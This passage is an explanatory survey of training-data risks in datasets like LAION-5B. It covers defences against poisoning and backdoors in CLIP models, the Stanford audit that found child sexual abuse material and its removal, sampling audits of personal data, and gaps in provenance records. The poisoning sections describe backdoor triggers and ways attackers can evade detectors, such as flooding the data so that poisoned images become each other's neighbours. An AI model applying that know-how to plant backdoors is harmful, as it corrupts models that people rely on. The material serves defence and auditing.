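Robust training leaves suspicious images in the dataset but limits what the model can learn from them. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) describes one such method, SafeCLIP, which relies on a poisoned image and its caption having different subjects. In the earlier example, the attacker paired a lighthouse photograph with captions about apples.

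1. For five passes through the data, the model learns from images and captions separately. The photograph moves towards other lighthouses and its captions move towards other texts about apples. The model has not yet learned to connect pictures with words, so it cannot learn the false connection.
2. For one pass, the model trains on the pairs in the usual way but with very small adjustments, about a hundredth of the normal size. This is enough to connect the large group of apple pictures with the large group of apple captions, but not enough to pull the lone lighthouse across.
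3. A program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results, one for well-matched pairs and one for the rest. Pairs that belong to the better group with a probability above 90% form the "safe" set, and all others form the "risky" set.
4. In the main training, the model learns the connection between image and caption only from the safe set. It continues to learn from the images and captions of the risky set separately. After each pass, the program ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

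The initial selection is very strict. In a sample of 1 million CC3M pairs, only 11.4% entered the safe set at first, so nearly nine in ten clean pairs counted as risky. Poisoned pairs made up 0.000375% of this first safe set, or less than one pair in 114,000, compared with 0.05% of the whole sample. Excluding clean pairs matters less here than it would for a method that deletes suspected pairs, because most return later. After 64 passes, 80% of the data was in the safe set.

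The method is sensitive to the number of cautious passes in step 2, which is normally one. With none, 12.3% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set, and with two, 6.8% did. Yang and colleagues found that after a single pass of normal CLIP training, poisoned pairs can no longer be distinguished from clean ones by the similarity of image and caption.

On CC3M, attacks that succeeded 58% to 100% of the time against ordinary training almost never worked against SafeCLIP. Average accuracy over ten tests was slightly higher than with ordinary training. RoCLIP, an earlier method from the same group, protected about as well on CC3M but lowered average accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. SafeCLIP's extra steps add the equivalent of about 11 passes to the usual 48, or 23% more computing. Yang and colleagues did not test SafeCLIP on more than 3 million pairs.

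Huang and colleagues got worse results when they ran SafeCLIP on CC3M themselves. The table compares attacks that both teams tried.

| Attack on CC3M | Success against SafeCLIP, Yang and colleagues | Success against SafeCLIP, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0% | 0% |
| Patch on images with fitting captions | 0% | 19.9% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0% | 9.4% |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 0.3% | 53.6% |
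| One image repeated with many captions | 0% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues poisoned a smaller share of the data in every row, so the strength of the attacks does not easily explain the difference. The last row looks worse than it is because Huang and colleagues attacked only one picture, so the result could only be 0% or 100%. They also used the whole 0.01%, or about 230 copies, on that picture, whereas Yang and colleagues divided 0.05% among 16 pictures, or fewer than 100 copies each if divided equally. The difference on the faint overlay is more troubling, since both teams tested it on many images. Until someone explains it, SafeCLIP's near-zero figures are best read as results for the particular triggers and settings its developers chose.

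CleanCLIP, which other researchers introduced in 2023, repairs a model after it has been trained. According to Yang and colleagues, it fine-tunes a poisoned CLIP model on a clean part of the training data, combining the usual loss with separate losses for images and captions. This avoids retraining from scratch, but the team has to know that the data it uses is clean. If poisoned pairs remain, the method can strengthen the backdoor, because the images with the trigger first form a tight group, which the usual loss can then link to the attacker's captions more easily. CleanCLIP also addresses only backdoors. For attacks on a single picture, the repair that Yang and colleagues cite needs a clean dataset as large as the original, and a team that had one could have trained on it in the first place.

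### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attackers who made no effort to avoid detection. Both teams tried to defeat their own methods, but neither tried everything that someone who controlled a few thousand links could do.

Huang and colleagues gave their attacker control of training and added a loss term that rewarded the model for giving poisoned images ordinary scores. The detector's AUC rose slightly, to 100%. They argue that an attacker can make an image look normal in one neighbourhood but not in all the neighbourhoods that random batches produce. They acknowledge that someone who poisons a dataset cannot control training. A more realistic attacker would train a CLIP model on the public data and search for triggers that keep poisoned images close to clean ones. The patch on images with matching captions comes closest to this attack, and it was already the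 hardest to detect.

An attacker can also evade a test that looks for isolated images by adding enough poisoned images that they become each other's neighbours. When Huang and colleagues raised the poisoned share to 10%, a batch contained about 200 images with the trigger, and DAO's AUC fell to 65%. Measuring the distance to the 256th neighbour instead of the 16th restored it to almost 100%. An attacker is unlikely to control 10% of LAION-5B, but could easily control that share of a small collection that people share for fine-tuning, such as those in the logo experiments.

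SafeCLIP could be vulnerable because it learns from images separately from their captions, even for pairs in the risky set. Yang and colleagues put a trigger on correctly captioned pictures of one subject, so that the model might learn to associate the trigger with that subject from the images alone. With up to 0.15% of 1 million pairs poisoned, 94.5% of these pictures went into the risky set and the attack never worked. They also considered an attack that uses a series of images blending gradually from one picture into another, but addressed it only with an argument, without reporting an experiment.

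## How illegal images were found in LAION-5B and removed

An illegal image can pass every test for poisoned data, because its file may be unchanged since the curator indexed it, its caption may be accurate, and a model trained on it may work normally. To recognise child sexual abuse material (CSAM), an auditor needs a list of images that authorised analysts have already identified, or help from an analyst who is legally allowed to view new ones. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the misuse of online services, used both to audit LAION-5B. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reports many hundreds of known illegal images among those the dataset linked to, and further candidates that outside bodies then verified.

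### How the audit worked

In August 2022, someone reported a row of LAION-5B to Hugging Face, which hosted the index, because the row's caption seemed to describe child abuse. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on the dataset replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) recounts this exchange and quotes Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, who wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

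That was weak evidence, because hardly anyone could lawfully look for such images. In the United States it is a crime to search for or view them, and university researchers have no general exemption. When the AI researcher Alex Champandard alerted Thiel to a suspicious caption, Thiel's team had to design an audit in which nobody at Stanford would see any images.

Thiel described the method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a perceptual hash of an image and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM. By default it accepted about five requests a second. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years, so the team had to choose which ones to check.

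1. **Selection.** The team sampled rows that seemed most likely to lead to illegal images, mainly those that LAION's own safety classifier had tagged as unsafe. An earlier sample, taken from the tip, had produced no matches.
2. **Hash matching.** The team sent the addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images itself.
3. **Verification.** The addresses of matching images went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose analysts can lawfully view them. The analysts rejected false matches and noted where they could not judge a person's age.
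4. **Similar images.** The team used the embeddings of confirmed images to find other rows with similar embeddings, and sent those to PhotoDNA too. A false match at this stage would have led the search to irrelevant pictures, which is why verification came first.
5. **Classification.** PhotoDNA recognises only images already on a list. For the rest, the team ran a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, on temporary cloud machines. C3P then examined the images with the highest scores.

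The team also compared exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of CSAM. So at least one version of the metadata must have included image hashes by late 2023, probably those LAION had computed that March.

In a trial run on the first segment of LAION-2B-multi, PhotoDNA first found 27 matches, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. A search for similar images then produced 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and 88 of these also matched. The 88 matches were of only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. A model is more likely to reproduce images that appear many times in its training data.

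The team reported the images' addresses to NCMEC and C3P so that the host websites could remove the images. C3P confirmed matches "where possible", according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, so not every suspected image received a human check.

### Why the published figures differ

Press reports of the audit give several totals. The top of 404 Media's article gives 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which outside bodies had validated. The other 2,218 lacked outside confirmation, but this does not mean that an analyst had judged them legal.

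*Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023) gives "at least 1,679" illegal images, and a later passage of the 404 Media article gives at least 2,000 suspected entries. Neither article explains how its number was reached. Revisions to the Stanford report are one possible reason the numbers differ, since 404 Media received the report before publication, and Stanford's record lists six modifications in the week after it appeared and a seventh in April 2024. The record doesn't show what changed, so the 1,679 figure can't be tied to a particular version or method. The figure lies between the validated and suspected totals and is consistent with both.

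The validated images make up about one in 5.8 million of the dataset's pairs, and the suspected ones about one in 1.8 million.

### Why the audit undercounts

About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked were already dead. If dead links had led to illegal images as often as live ones, the total would be about 43% higher than the audit found. Thiel expected the difference to be larger, because websites are more likely to delete illegal pictures than ordinary ones. He told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the total was two to five times the number found. Based on the audit's count of suspected images, that would be roughly 6,500 to 16,000, but he had no measurement to support the estimate.

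The methods themselves also missed images. PhotoDNA can't recognise a picture that no child-protection body has listed, and Thorn's classifier examined only the candidates it received. If LAION's safety classifier had scored an illegal image as harmless, the audit would probably have found it only through its resemblance to a confirmed image.

Strictly, only the 1,008 validated images are a minimum. The 3,226 could include some false matches as well as missing many real images.

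### How the images passed LAION's filter

LAION had tried to remove illegal images before release by comparing CLIP embeddings with a set of keywords. Thiel objected that some of the keywords named legal categories, which CLIP does not learn to recognise in images. He also criticised LAION for working without a child-protection organisation, which could have supplied hashes of known illegal images to check against during the crawl. He thought this would have removed every known image, which is too optimistic because even a perceptual hash can miss a heavily altered copy.

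Websites were part of the problem, because many large platforms check pictures for known CSAM only when someone uploads them. An image posted before a platform began checking, or before an analyst added it to a list of known CSAM, can stay online for years and be collected by a web crawl.

### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out, LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M. It urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected material. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION added that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of such data.

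LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION beforehand. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first so that it can act. The complaint has some merit. LAION withdrew the index as soon as it knew, so an earlier warning would probably have led to an earlier withdrawal.

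Publishing a corrected index was harder than withdrawing the old one, because if LAION had deleted only the illegal rows, anyone with both versions could have compared them to get a list of links to CSAM. Thiel told Hendrix that he had started the project expecting to find and remove the bad links, but came to think the datasets needed a much larger change, such as leaving out all explicit images or all images of children.

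For the new release, LAION matched the image hashes it had computed in March 2023 against lists from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and reports CSAM. One further match came from a list of hashed web addresses. LAION's staff did not have to open any of the links.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
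| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links, presumably because some links appeared on more than one list. The 2,236 include the 1,008 from Thiel's audit. LAION also removed links to pictures that revealed private information about children, after Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links.

LAION also deleted tens of millions of other rows to hide the illegal links among harmless ones. It published the result in two versions on 30 August 2024.

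| Version | What else LAION removed | Rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | rows flagged by both the safety classifier and a filter for suspicious caption words | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | most other sexual content | 176 million (3.0%) |

In the first version, the 2,236 links make up about one in 29,000 of the deleted rows. The research-safe version is a subset of the research version, which still contains much legal pornography. (LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5.53 billion pairs, about 150 million fewer than even the larger deletion would leave, and does not explain the difference.)

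LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, which is reasonable because many of the links were probably dead. LAION also argues that the number refutes estimates of many thousands, but this doesn't follow, because the comparison used exact hashes, which miss resized copies, and no list includes images that analysts have never seen. Even on Thiel's list, at least 1,400 of the 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records.

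LAION also subtracts the 1,008 validated links from the 2,236 and concludes that the remaining 1,228 were very likely dead. Some of those may have been live but unconfirmed, because the 1,008 were only the links that outside analysts had validated.

The later comparison did have one advantage over the audit, because LAION had computed its hashes several months before Thiel's team began and could identify images that had since gone offline. The broader deletions probably also removed some illegal images that were not on any list, but nobody knows how many.

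### Old copies of the dataset

People who already have LAION-5B can clean their copy without downloading the images again. They can compare their index with Re-LAION-5B, remove every row that is missing from the new version, and delete the corresponding images. To do this, they need a way to trace each image file to its row, such as its web address. A team that kept only the images and new captions would have to match the files another way.

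Aubin and colleagues cleaned the LAION images in their 2026 dataset MONET in this way, so they must have started from material collected with the old index. Data from the unrevised version was therefore still in use in 2026, at least as source material for a cleaned dataset.

It is less clear how widely the old index still circulates. LAION took down every accessible copy it knew of, including derived datasets, but 404 Media reported in December 2023 that many other copies were public. In August 2024, LAION was still urging laboratories that used the old version to switch. Nobody appears to have published a count of the copies that remain in 2026, and no such count could include those on private machines.

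A local copy raises a more serious legal problem than an index, because it contains the pictures. Thiel said the relevant laws mostly address deliberate possession, and that nobody was sure how they applied to someone with a thousand illegal images among billions.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Cleaning an index does not change models that developers have already trained. Training on an image makes small adjustments to millions of numbers in the model, so there is no single entry to delete as there is in the index. The only sure way to remove the image's influence is to train the model again without it.

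Thiel was most concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway released in 2022. In his report, he recommended that websites stop distributing models based on it unless someone had added safety measures. He estimated there were probably thousands of these models, because anyone can fine-tune the original. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn found that offenders still preferred models derived from this version.

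It is uncertain how much the illegal images contributed to that misuse. The developers had also trained the model on legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children, and a generator can combine subjects that it learned separately. Thiel wrote that the number of illegal images does not necessarily mean they had a drastic effect beyond this, but that they probably had some effect, and that repeated images could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. No one seems to have tested the effect directly by training the same model with and without the illegal images, which would itself be unlawful. Removing CSAM from the data would not be enough to make a generator safe, because the model could still combine what it learned from legal images. Thiel also recommended keeping images of children and sexual content apart in training.

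Stability AI, which had funded the model's development, told 404 Media that Runway had released version 1.5 and that Stability AI's own models used a filtered subset of LAION-5B. "Filtered" does not necessarily mean screened for CSAM, because the filters behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion, such as those for language, size and appearance, did not check images against known CSAM.

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, one day before LAION released the cleaned index and eight months after the audit. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, a researcher had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted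 models".

Taking a model off its official page makes it harder to find but doesn't remove existing copies or derivatives. The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, and 404 Media counted five such cases by the end of 2023. Ordering deletion works far better for a model that one company keeps on its own servers than for one that many people have downloaded.

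### Findings in other datasets

Fortune (2023) pointed out that Stanford had scanned only LAION's data, so other public collections could contain similar images. Two later cases confirm that the problem extends beyond LAION.

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material involving minors. That is about one image in 1,000, a far higher share than Thiel found in LAION-5B, but NudeNet is much more likely to contain such images because it consists largely of explicit pictures. This count is also incomplete, because C3P looked only for material it already knew.

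NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. C3P looked more closely at 50 of these projects and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. The website that offered the dataset removed the identified images after C3P sent a notice, but this could not affect copies that researchers had made over the previous six years.

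The other case involves private data that Amazon gathered for AI training. Amazon made hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC in 2025 about material it had found in this data, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon said that it had removed the material before training and that the reports came from matches with known images of real victims. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, put the number of reports for the first half of the year at 380,000 and noted that many people had wrongly taken them as evidence of a large volume of AI-generated abuse images.

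The number of illegal images in Amazon's data could be much smaller than the number of reports. Amazon deliberately used a wide matching tolerance, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". Thiel's team counted matches as validated only after sending them to C3P for checking, so the two totals are not comparable. Amazon also did not disclose which datasets it had scanned, and there is no evidence that they included LAION-5B.

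NCMEC could do little with the reports because they contained almost no information about where the images had come from. Its staff told Amazon that the reports were "inactionable". Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to a statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they also scan training data and had reported possible CSAM. Meta and Anthropic said they scan too. Anthropic had made no reports from its training data, and Meta would not comment on whether it had found anything. NCMEC said companies other than Amazon sent very few AI-related reports but included details that police could use.

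### The dispute over open release

LAION's critics argue that it should not have published an index that nobody had properly checked. LAION knew of the risk, as its lead engineer had written in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to exclude links to illegal images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". Fortune reports Thiel's view that competition led developers to rush many generative AI projects to market. He told 404 Media that websites should no longer offer the LAION datasets for download, though he saw a possible case for keeping copies for research.

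Child-protection workers also object on behalf of the people pictured, regardless of how the images affect a model. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, said it matters greatly to victims that their images are excluded from anywhere they circulate, including datasets.

LAION replies that open datasets let other scientists reproduce results and let anyone inspect the contents, while companies such as OpenAI and Google do not let outsiders check their training data. Thiel agrees with much of this. He told Hendrix that his audit was possible only because the developers had been open about their data, and that he suspected closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. He also wanted companies to open their datasets to public audit.

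Amazon's scan may have kept illegal images out of its models, but its reports gave investigators no way to find the source, which strengthens LAION's case in one respect. Every row of LAION-5B includes a web address, so Thiel's team could tell NCMEC and C3P where each image was, and those organizations could ask the website to remove it.

The argument that anyone can inspect an open dataset is weaker for CSAM than for other content, because the law prevents most people from looking for it. LAION-5B was public for 21 months before an audit established that it linked to CSAM, and the audit depended on PhotoDNA, C3P and NCMEC. An auditor with the same help could have examined the index under a private agreement before its release. Open access made the audit possible without LAION's permission, but it also allowed an unknown number of people to download the images before then.

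Access to Re-LAION-5B is somewhat more restricted than access to the original. Users must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION strongly advises against using it in commercial products, although its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. LAION cannot recall downloaded copies if someone later finds another illegal link.

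## How audits estimate what a dataset contains

Thiel's team could compare LAION-5B with lists of known illegal images, but nobody keeps a list of all résumés, passports or photographs of school events. An auditor looking for these must examine the images, or the captions and web addresses that come with them. The auditor can examine a random sample and scale up the result to estimate how common something is, or search the whole dataset for images that resemble a description or an example. A search can find rare images, but it seldom shows how many it missed.

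### Résumés in a sample of CommonPool

Hong and colleagues looked for personal information in the smallest version of CommonPool, which they downloaded in April 2025. It is a random sample of 12.8 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs (0.1%), so each item they found represents about 1,000 in the full dataset.

Even this sample was far too large for people to look through, so software chose what they should see. One program read any text in the images. Another, Microsoft's Presidio, flagged names, addresses and identification numbers in that text and in the captions. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so the team counted only what a person had confirmed. For résumés, the selection had three steps:

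1. **Keywords.** A program searched the text in the images for terms such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter", and excluded templates with filler text. It found 3,770 matches, and the team obtained 3,634 of the images.
2. **Inspection.** The team discarded images that did not show a legible résumé or that clearly described an invented person. This left 805.
3. **Confirmation.** For each remaining résumé, the team looked for a public profile or news article about someone with the same name and at least three matching details, such as job title, city and graduation year. They confirmed 168.

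Multiplying 168 by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such images in CommonPool, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Hong and colleagues' headline figure, "at least 136,000", is the lower end of that interval.

The interval accounts for chance, since another random 0.1% of CommonPool would have contained a somewhat different number of résumés. When the items are rare, the count typically varies by about its own square root, which is 13 for a count of 168. A 95% interval usually extends about twice the square root in each direction. Hong and colleagues used about 2.5 times the square root because they calculated several intervals and wanted 95% confidence that all of them were right (a Bonferroni correction).

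The interval does not account for résumés the audit failed to recognise, either because the keywords were in English or because many real people have no public profile to match. If all 805 legible résumés described real people, the estimate would be about 805,000. These are counts of images rather than people, and 20 of the confirmed résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

Of the 168 confirmed résumés, 112 included a physical address, and some listed the writer's disability, religion or children. The team reports examples of passports, driving licences and credit cards but gives no estimated total for them.

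### Faces that automatic blurring missed

CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, using a face detector called SCRFD. To find out how many faces SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran a different detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images from their sample.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| SCRFD found at least one face | about 25,000 |
| Rekognition found at least one face | about 19,000 |
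| Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none | 1,445 |
| A person confirmed a human face in one of these 1,445 | 854 |

The other 591 images showed drawings or cartoons (357) or had no face (234). A rate of 854 in 100,000 corresponds to 109 million images in CommonPool, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. This estimate is more precise than the one for résumés, even though its sample was less than a hundredth the size, because missed faces are much more common.

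The true number is probably higher, because Rekognition also misses faces and the team did not count images in which SCRFD had found only some of the faces. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, the area of a 20 by 20 square, which may be too small to identify anyone. But in 48 of the 854 images, the face unambiguously belonged to a child under 13, which would correspond to about 6 million images in the full dataset.

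### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

Samples can also show whether one dataset contains more of something than another. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en in *Into the LAION's Den*. They used a language program called pysentimiento to estimate three probabilities for each caption: that it was hateful, that it targeted a specific group, and that it was aggressive. They counted a caption if any of the three exceeded 0.5.

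By this measure, 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M failed (interval 0.292% to 0.304%), compared with 0.344% in LAION-2B-en (0.341% to 0.347%). Birhane and colleagues describe this as a rise of about 12%, a cautious figure based on the top of the lower interval and the bottom of the higher one. The central estimate rises by 15%.

The difference between the datasets is more reliable than either percentage. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless captions, nearly all the captions it flagged in LAION-400M would be harmless. It rated one LAION-400M caption, a political headline about immigration and taxes, 90% likely to be hateful. Such errors probably affect both datasets similarly, so they are less likely to explain the difference.

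The gap does not show that size itself makes a dataset more hateful. Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl as it expanded, and note that it also loosened its CLIP filter.

They also applied the rate from the LAION-400M sample to the larger LAION-2B-en. The upper end of the confidence interval predicted 7.1 million failing captions, but the sample from LAION-2B-en itself indicates about 8 million. A confidence interval is valid only for the dataset that was sampled. This does not affect Hong and colleagues' estimates, because their sample came from CommonPool itself.

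An audit of images alone would have missed much of the hateful text in captions. Among pairs whose images LAION's safety classifier marked as safe, 0.24% of captions scored above 0.5 for hatefulness.

### Why samples miss rare images

Résumés and faces are common enough for a 0.1% sample to contain well over a hundred of each. Suppose instead that a dataset contains only *K* images of the kind an auditor is looking for, and that the sample is a random fraction *f* of the dataset. The sample will contain *fK* of these images on average, and the probability that it contains none is

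$$P(0)=(1-f)^K\approx e^{-fK}$$

Thiel's audit of LAION-5B found 3,226 suspected illegal images and 1,008 validated ones among 5.85 billion pairs. The table shows what a 0.1% sample (5.85 million pairs) would contain if those were the true totals.

| Target images in the dataset | Average number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,008 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 3,226 | 3.2 | 4% |
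| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero |

These chances hold only if the auditor recognises every target image. An auditor who recognised only half would have a 20% chance of finding none of the 3,226.

Sampling measures common content well, but it gives only a very rough estimate of rare content, even when the sample contains a few target images. If the sample contained three, the 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset would be about 600 to 8,800 images. If it contained none, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the dataset had fewer than about 3,000. To estimate a true total of 1,008 to within 20%, the auditor would need to examine about a tenth of the dataset, or more than 500 million images.

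Running a detector on every image removes the sampling error but not the detector's mistakes. Girrbach and colleagues used a detector to mark the people in all the LAION-400M images they could download. A human checker found a missing or wrong mark in 35 of 200 images.

### Searching by embedding

An auditor looking for one rare kind of image can search the whole dataset using CLIP embeddings. A program ranks every image by how similar its embedding is to that of a description or an example picture. LAION released a public search page of this kind with LAION-400M in 2021.

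Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, used that page for an early audit. Searches for ordinary words for women, including words for relatives and nationalities, returned pornographic pictures, although LAION had estimated that such images made up less than 1% of the dataset. The results proved that the dataset contained these pictures but not that they were common, because a search engine can favour certain images, so the team also searched the captions directly. The word "Latina" appeared in 37,769 captions, and in 28% of these image-caption pairs, the caption or the image's address contained a term from a short list of sexual words. The same was true of 16% of the 16,766 pairs with "nun" in the caption.

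Those percentages are also uncertain. The word list included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses, and if the program matched parts of words, "hot" would also have matched every address containing "photo". LAION's tags marked only 918 of the 10,658 flagged "Latina" pairs as explicit and 5,724 as unsure. Birhane and her co-authors took this as evidence that the tags were unreliable, but their word list could explain some of the disagreement.

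Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, measured the errors of embedding search more carefully. They looked for pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, because expectant parents often share these pictures online and the scans can show a name, hospital and date. The team compared simple similarity searches with classifiers trained to recognise ultrasounds from CLIP embeddings. They trained and tested the methods on 9,900 images they collected from the web, half of which were pregnancy ultrasounds in some form, including photographs of families holding a scan.

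| Method | Other images wrongly accepted | Ultrasounds missed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to 22 example pictures | 10.6% | 34.8% |
| Similarity to 100 written descriptions | 8.5% | 25.1% |
| Best trained classifier | 1.4% | 4.0% |

Similarity search did worse partly because CLIP embeds pictures of babies and pregnant women close to ultrasounds. The team therefore ran the best classifier on all of LAION-400M, and it flagged 1,364 images. Duplicate-detection software reduced these to 1,045, and manual inspection left 833 unique images. A random 0.1% sample of the dataset would have contained about one of them.

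The test results are weak evidence of how many ultrasounds the classifier missed in LAION-400M. A false-alarm rate of 1.4% would have produced nearly 6 million false alarms in a dataset of that size, but the classifier flagged only 1,364 images. False alarms were evidently much more likely in the test than in the real dataset, probably because the team had deliberately included other kinds of ultrasound among the images the classifier was supposed to reject. The 4% miss rate may be equally unrepresentative.

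Lohanimit and colleagues also looked directly for ultrasounds that the classifier had missed. In a part of the dataset with 1 million images, they inspected the 1,872 that the classifier had only narrowly rejected and found no ultrasounds. This is weak evidence that the classifier missed few, because at the rate found in the whole dataset, a million images would contain only two or three ultrasounds. Even if the classifier had missed half as many as it found, the check could easily have found none. The check also excluded any ultrasounds that the classifier had confidently rejected.

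### Private details in the ultrasound images

To find private information, the team enlarged and rotated the 833 images, extracted their text with software, and used Presidio to pick out names, places, dates and phone numbers. Presidio detected at least one of these in 191 images (23%) and all four in 18. Baby shower invitations were a particular concern because they often combine the parents' names with an address, a date and a phone number.

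The abstract mentions "thousands" of private details, but the results list 677 in the unique images and 1,193 when duplicates are counted separately. Two members of the team checked 200 images by hand and found that 62% of the names the software reported were correct, and that it had detected only 35% of the names present. If those rates apply to all 833 images, about 141 of the 228 names it reported are real, and the images contain about 400 names in total.

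Not all of the 833 images show a real patient's scan. One group consists of 33 pictures of ultrasound machines, and "stock" is among the most frequent caption words in two other groups, which suggests they include commercial photographs.

### Photographs of children

An investigation can also begin with particular people. In 2024, Human Rights Watch found that personal photographs of Australian children, including some that schools had posted, had become AI training data (*Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse*, 2026). Such pictures can reveal a child's name, location and schedule.

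Finding individual photographs of children is enough to prove that a dataset contains them and to request their removal, as Human Rights Watch did with LAION, but not to estimate how many others there are. The CommonPool sample indicates that millions of images may show children's unblurred faces, but it provides little information about how much harm each image could do.

Human Rights Watch also reports that Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts that misused pictures from schools' websites and social media. Much of the material was AI-generated, including sexualised fakes. These cases show why the photographs are sensitive, but they are not evidence that the offenders used a training dataset, since the offenders could have copied the pictures directly from the schools' pages.

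### Who can carry out these audits

The methods differ in cost as well as in what they can establish.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of images | how common something is | misses rare content | millions of downloads and manual checks |
| Embedding search | that certain images are present, and a minimum number | unknown number missed | published embeddings, and manual checks of the results |
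| Caption search or classification | how often certain language occurs | says little about the images | only the index |
| Investigation of individual cases | that a particular person's image is present | no estimate of the total | time and knowledge of the people or places |

Captions take the fewest resources to examine. According to *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), the LAION-2B-en index takes up only 321 gigabytes. Embedding search is also practical when the curator has published the embeddings, because the auditor needs to download only the images the search finds.

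Auditing the images themselves costs much more. In their 2023 study, Birhane and colleagues noticed many screenshots in the LAION datasets but could not afford the computing and image-analysis services needed to estimate their share. They argue that assembling a web-scale dataset takes fewer resources than auditing it, and that audits usually fall to researchers with little money. Large companies could pay for such audits, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's audit of its own data. Birhane and colleagues therefore want funders and regulators to help provide independent auditors with computing power.

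The law limits some audits more than money does. Hong and colleagues could open a résumé to check it, and their university's ethics board did not class the work as research on human subjects. They still kept the images on a secure server and changed personal details in the examples they published. No university team could legally open suspected CSAM to check it. Random sampling is also risky, because an auditor who downloaded 0.1% of the original LAION-5B would probably have stored at least one suspected image, possibly without finding it.

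### Why search tools also help other people find someone's images

LAION presented its search tool as a way for people to find their own pictures and ask for their removal. But the tool only compares embeddings and has no way to identify who is searching. A stalker who enters a description of a woman's ultrasound, or uploads a copy of it, gets the same list of similar images, captions and web addresses that she would. Hong and colleagues warn that people can use the tool to gather information about others, and Lohanimit and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt their own method to find victims for identity theft or harassment. Lohanimit and colleagues promised not to share their ultrasound collection and to delete it, along with the classifiers, at the end of the project.

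Other privacy measures have the same drawback. The face positions that CommonPool's curators published for blurring also let anyone cut the faces out and collect them.

An operator could ask users to prove their identity before searching, but this would require collecting more personal data and would not affect people who ran the search on their own computers. LAION's public search page is no longer available, so most people who only want to find their own pictures have lost the easiest way to do so. The code is still available, so someone with technical skills can still search for other people's pictures.

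## What the records say about origin, consent and rights

LAION-5B's index records where a program found each image and how models scored it, but almost nothing about the people who made it, own it or appear in it. People who find their own picture in the dataset therefore learn little from the index about how it got there or whom to ask.

### What one row leaves out

The row for the photograph captioned "Green Apple Chair" is typical. The table lists questions that someone with a claim to a picture might have, and how fully the row answers them.

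| Question | Nearest information in the row | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the image? | web address | the photographer's name |
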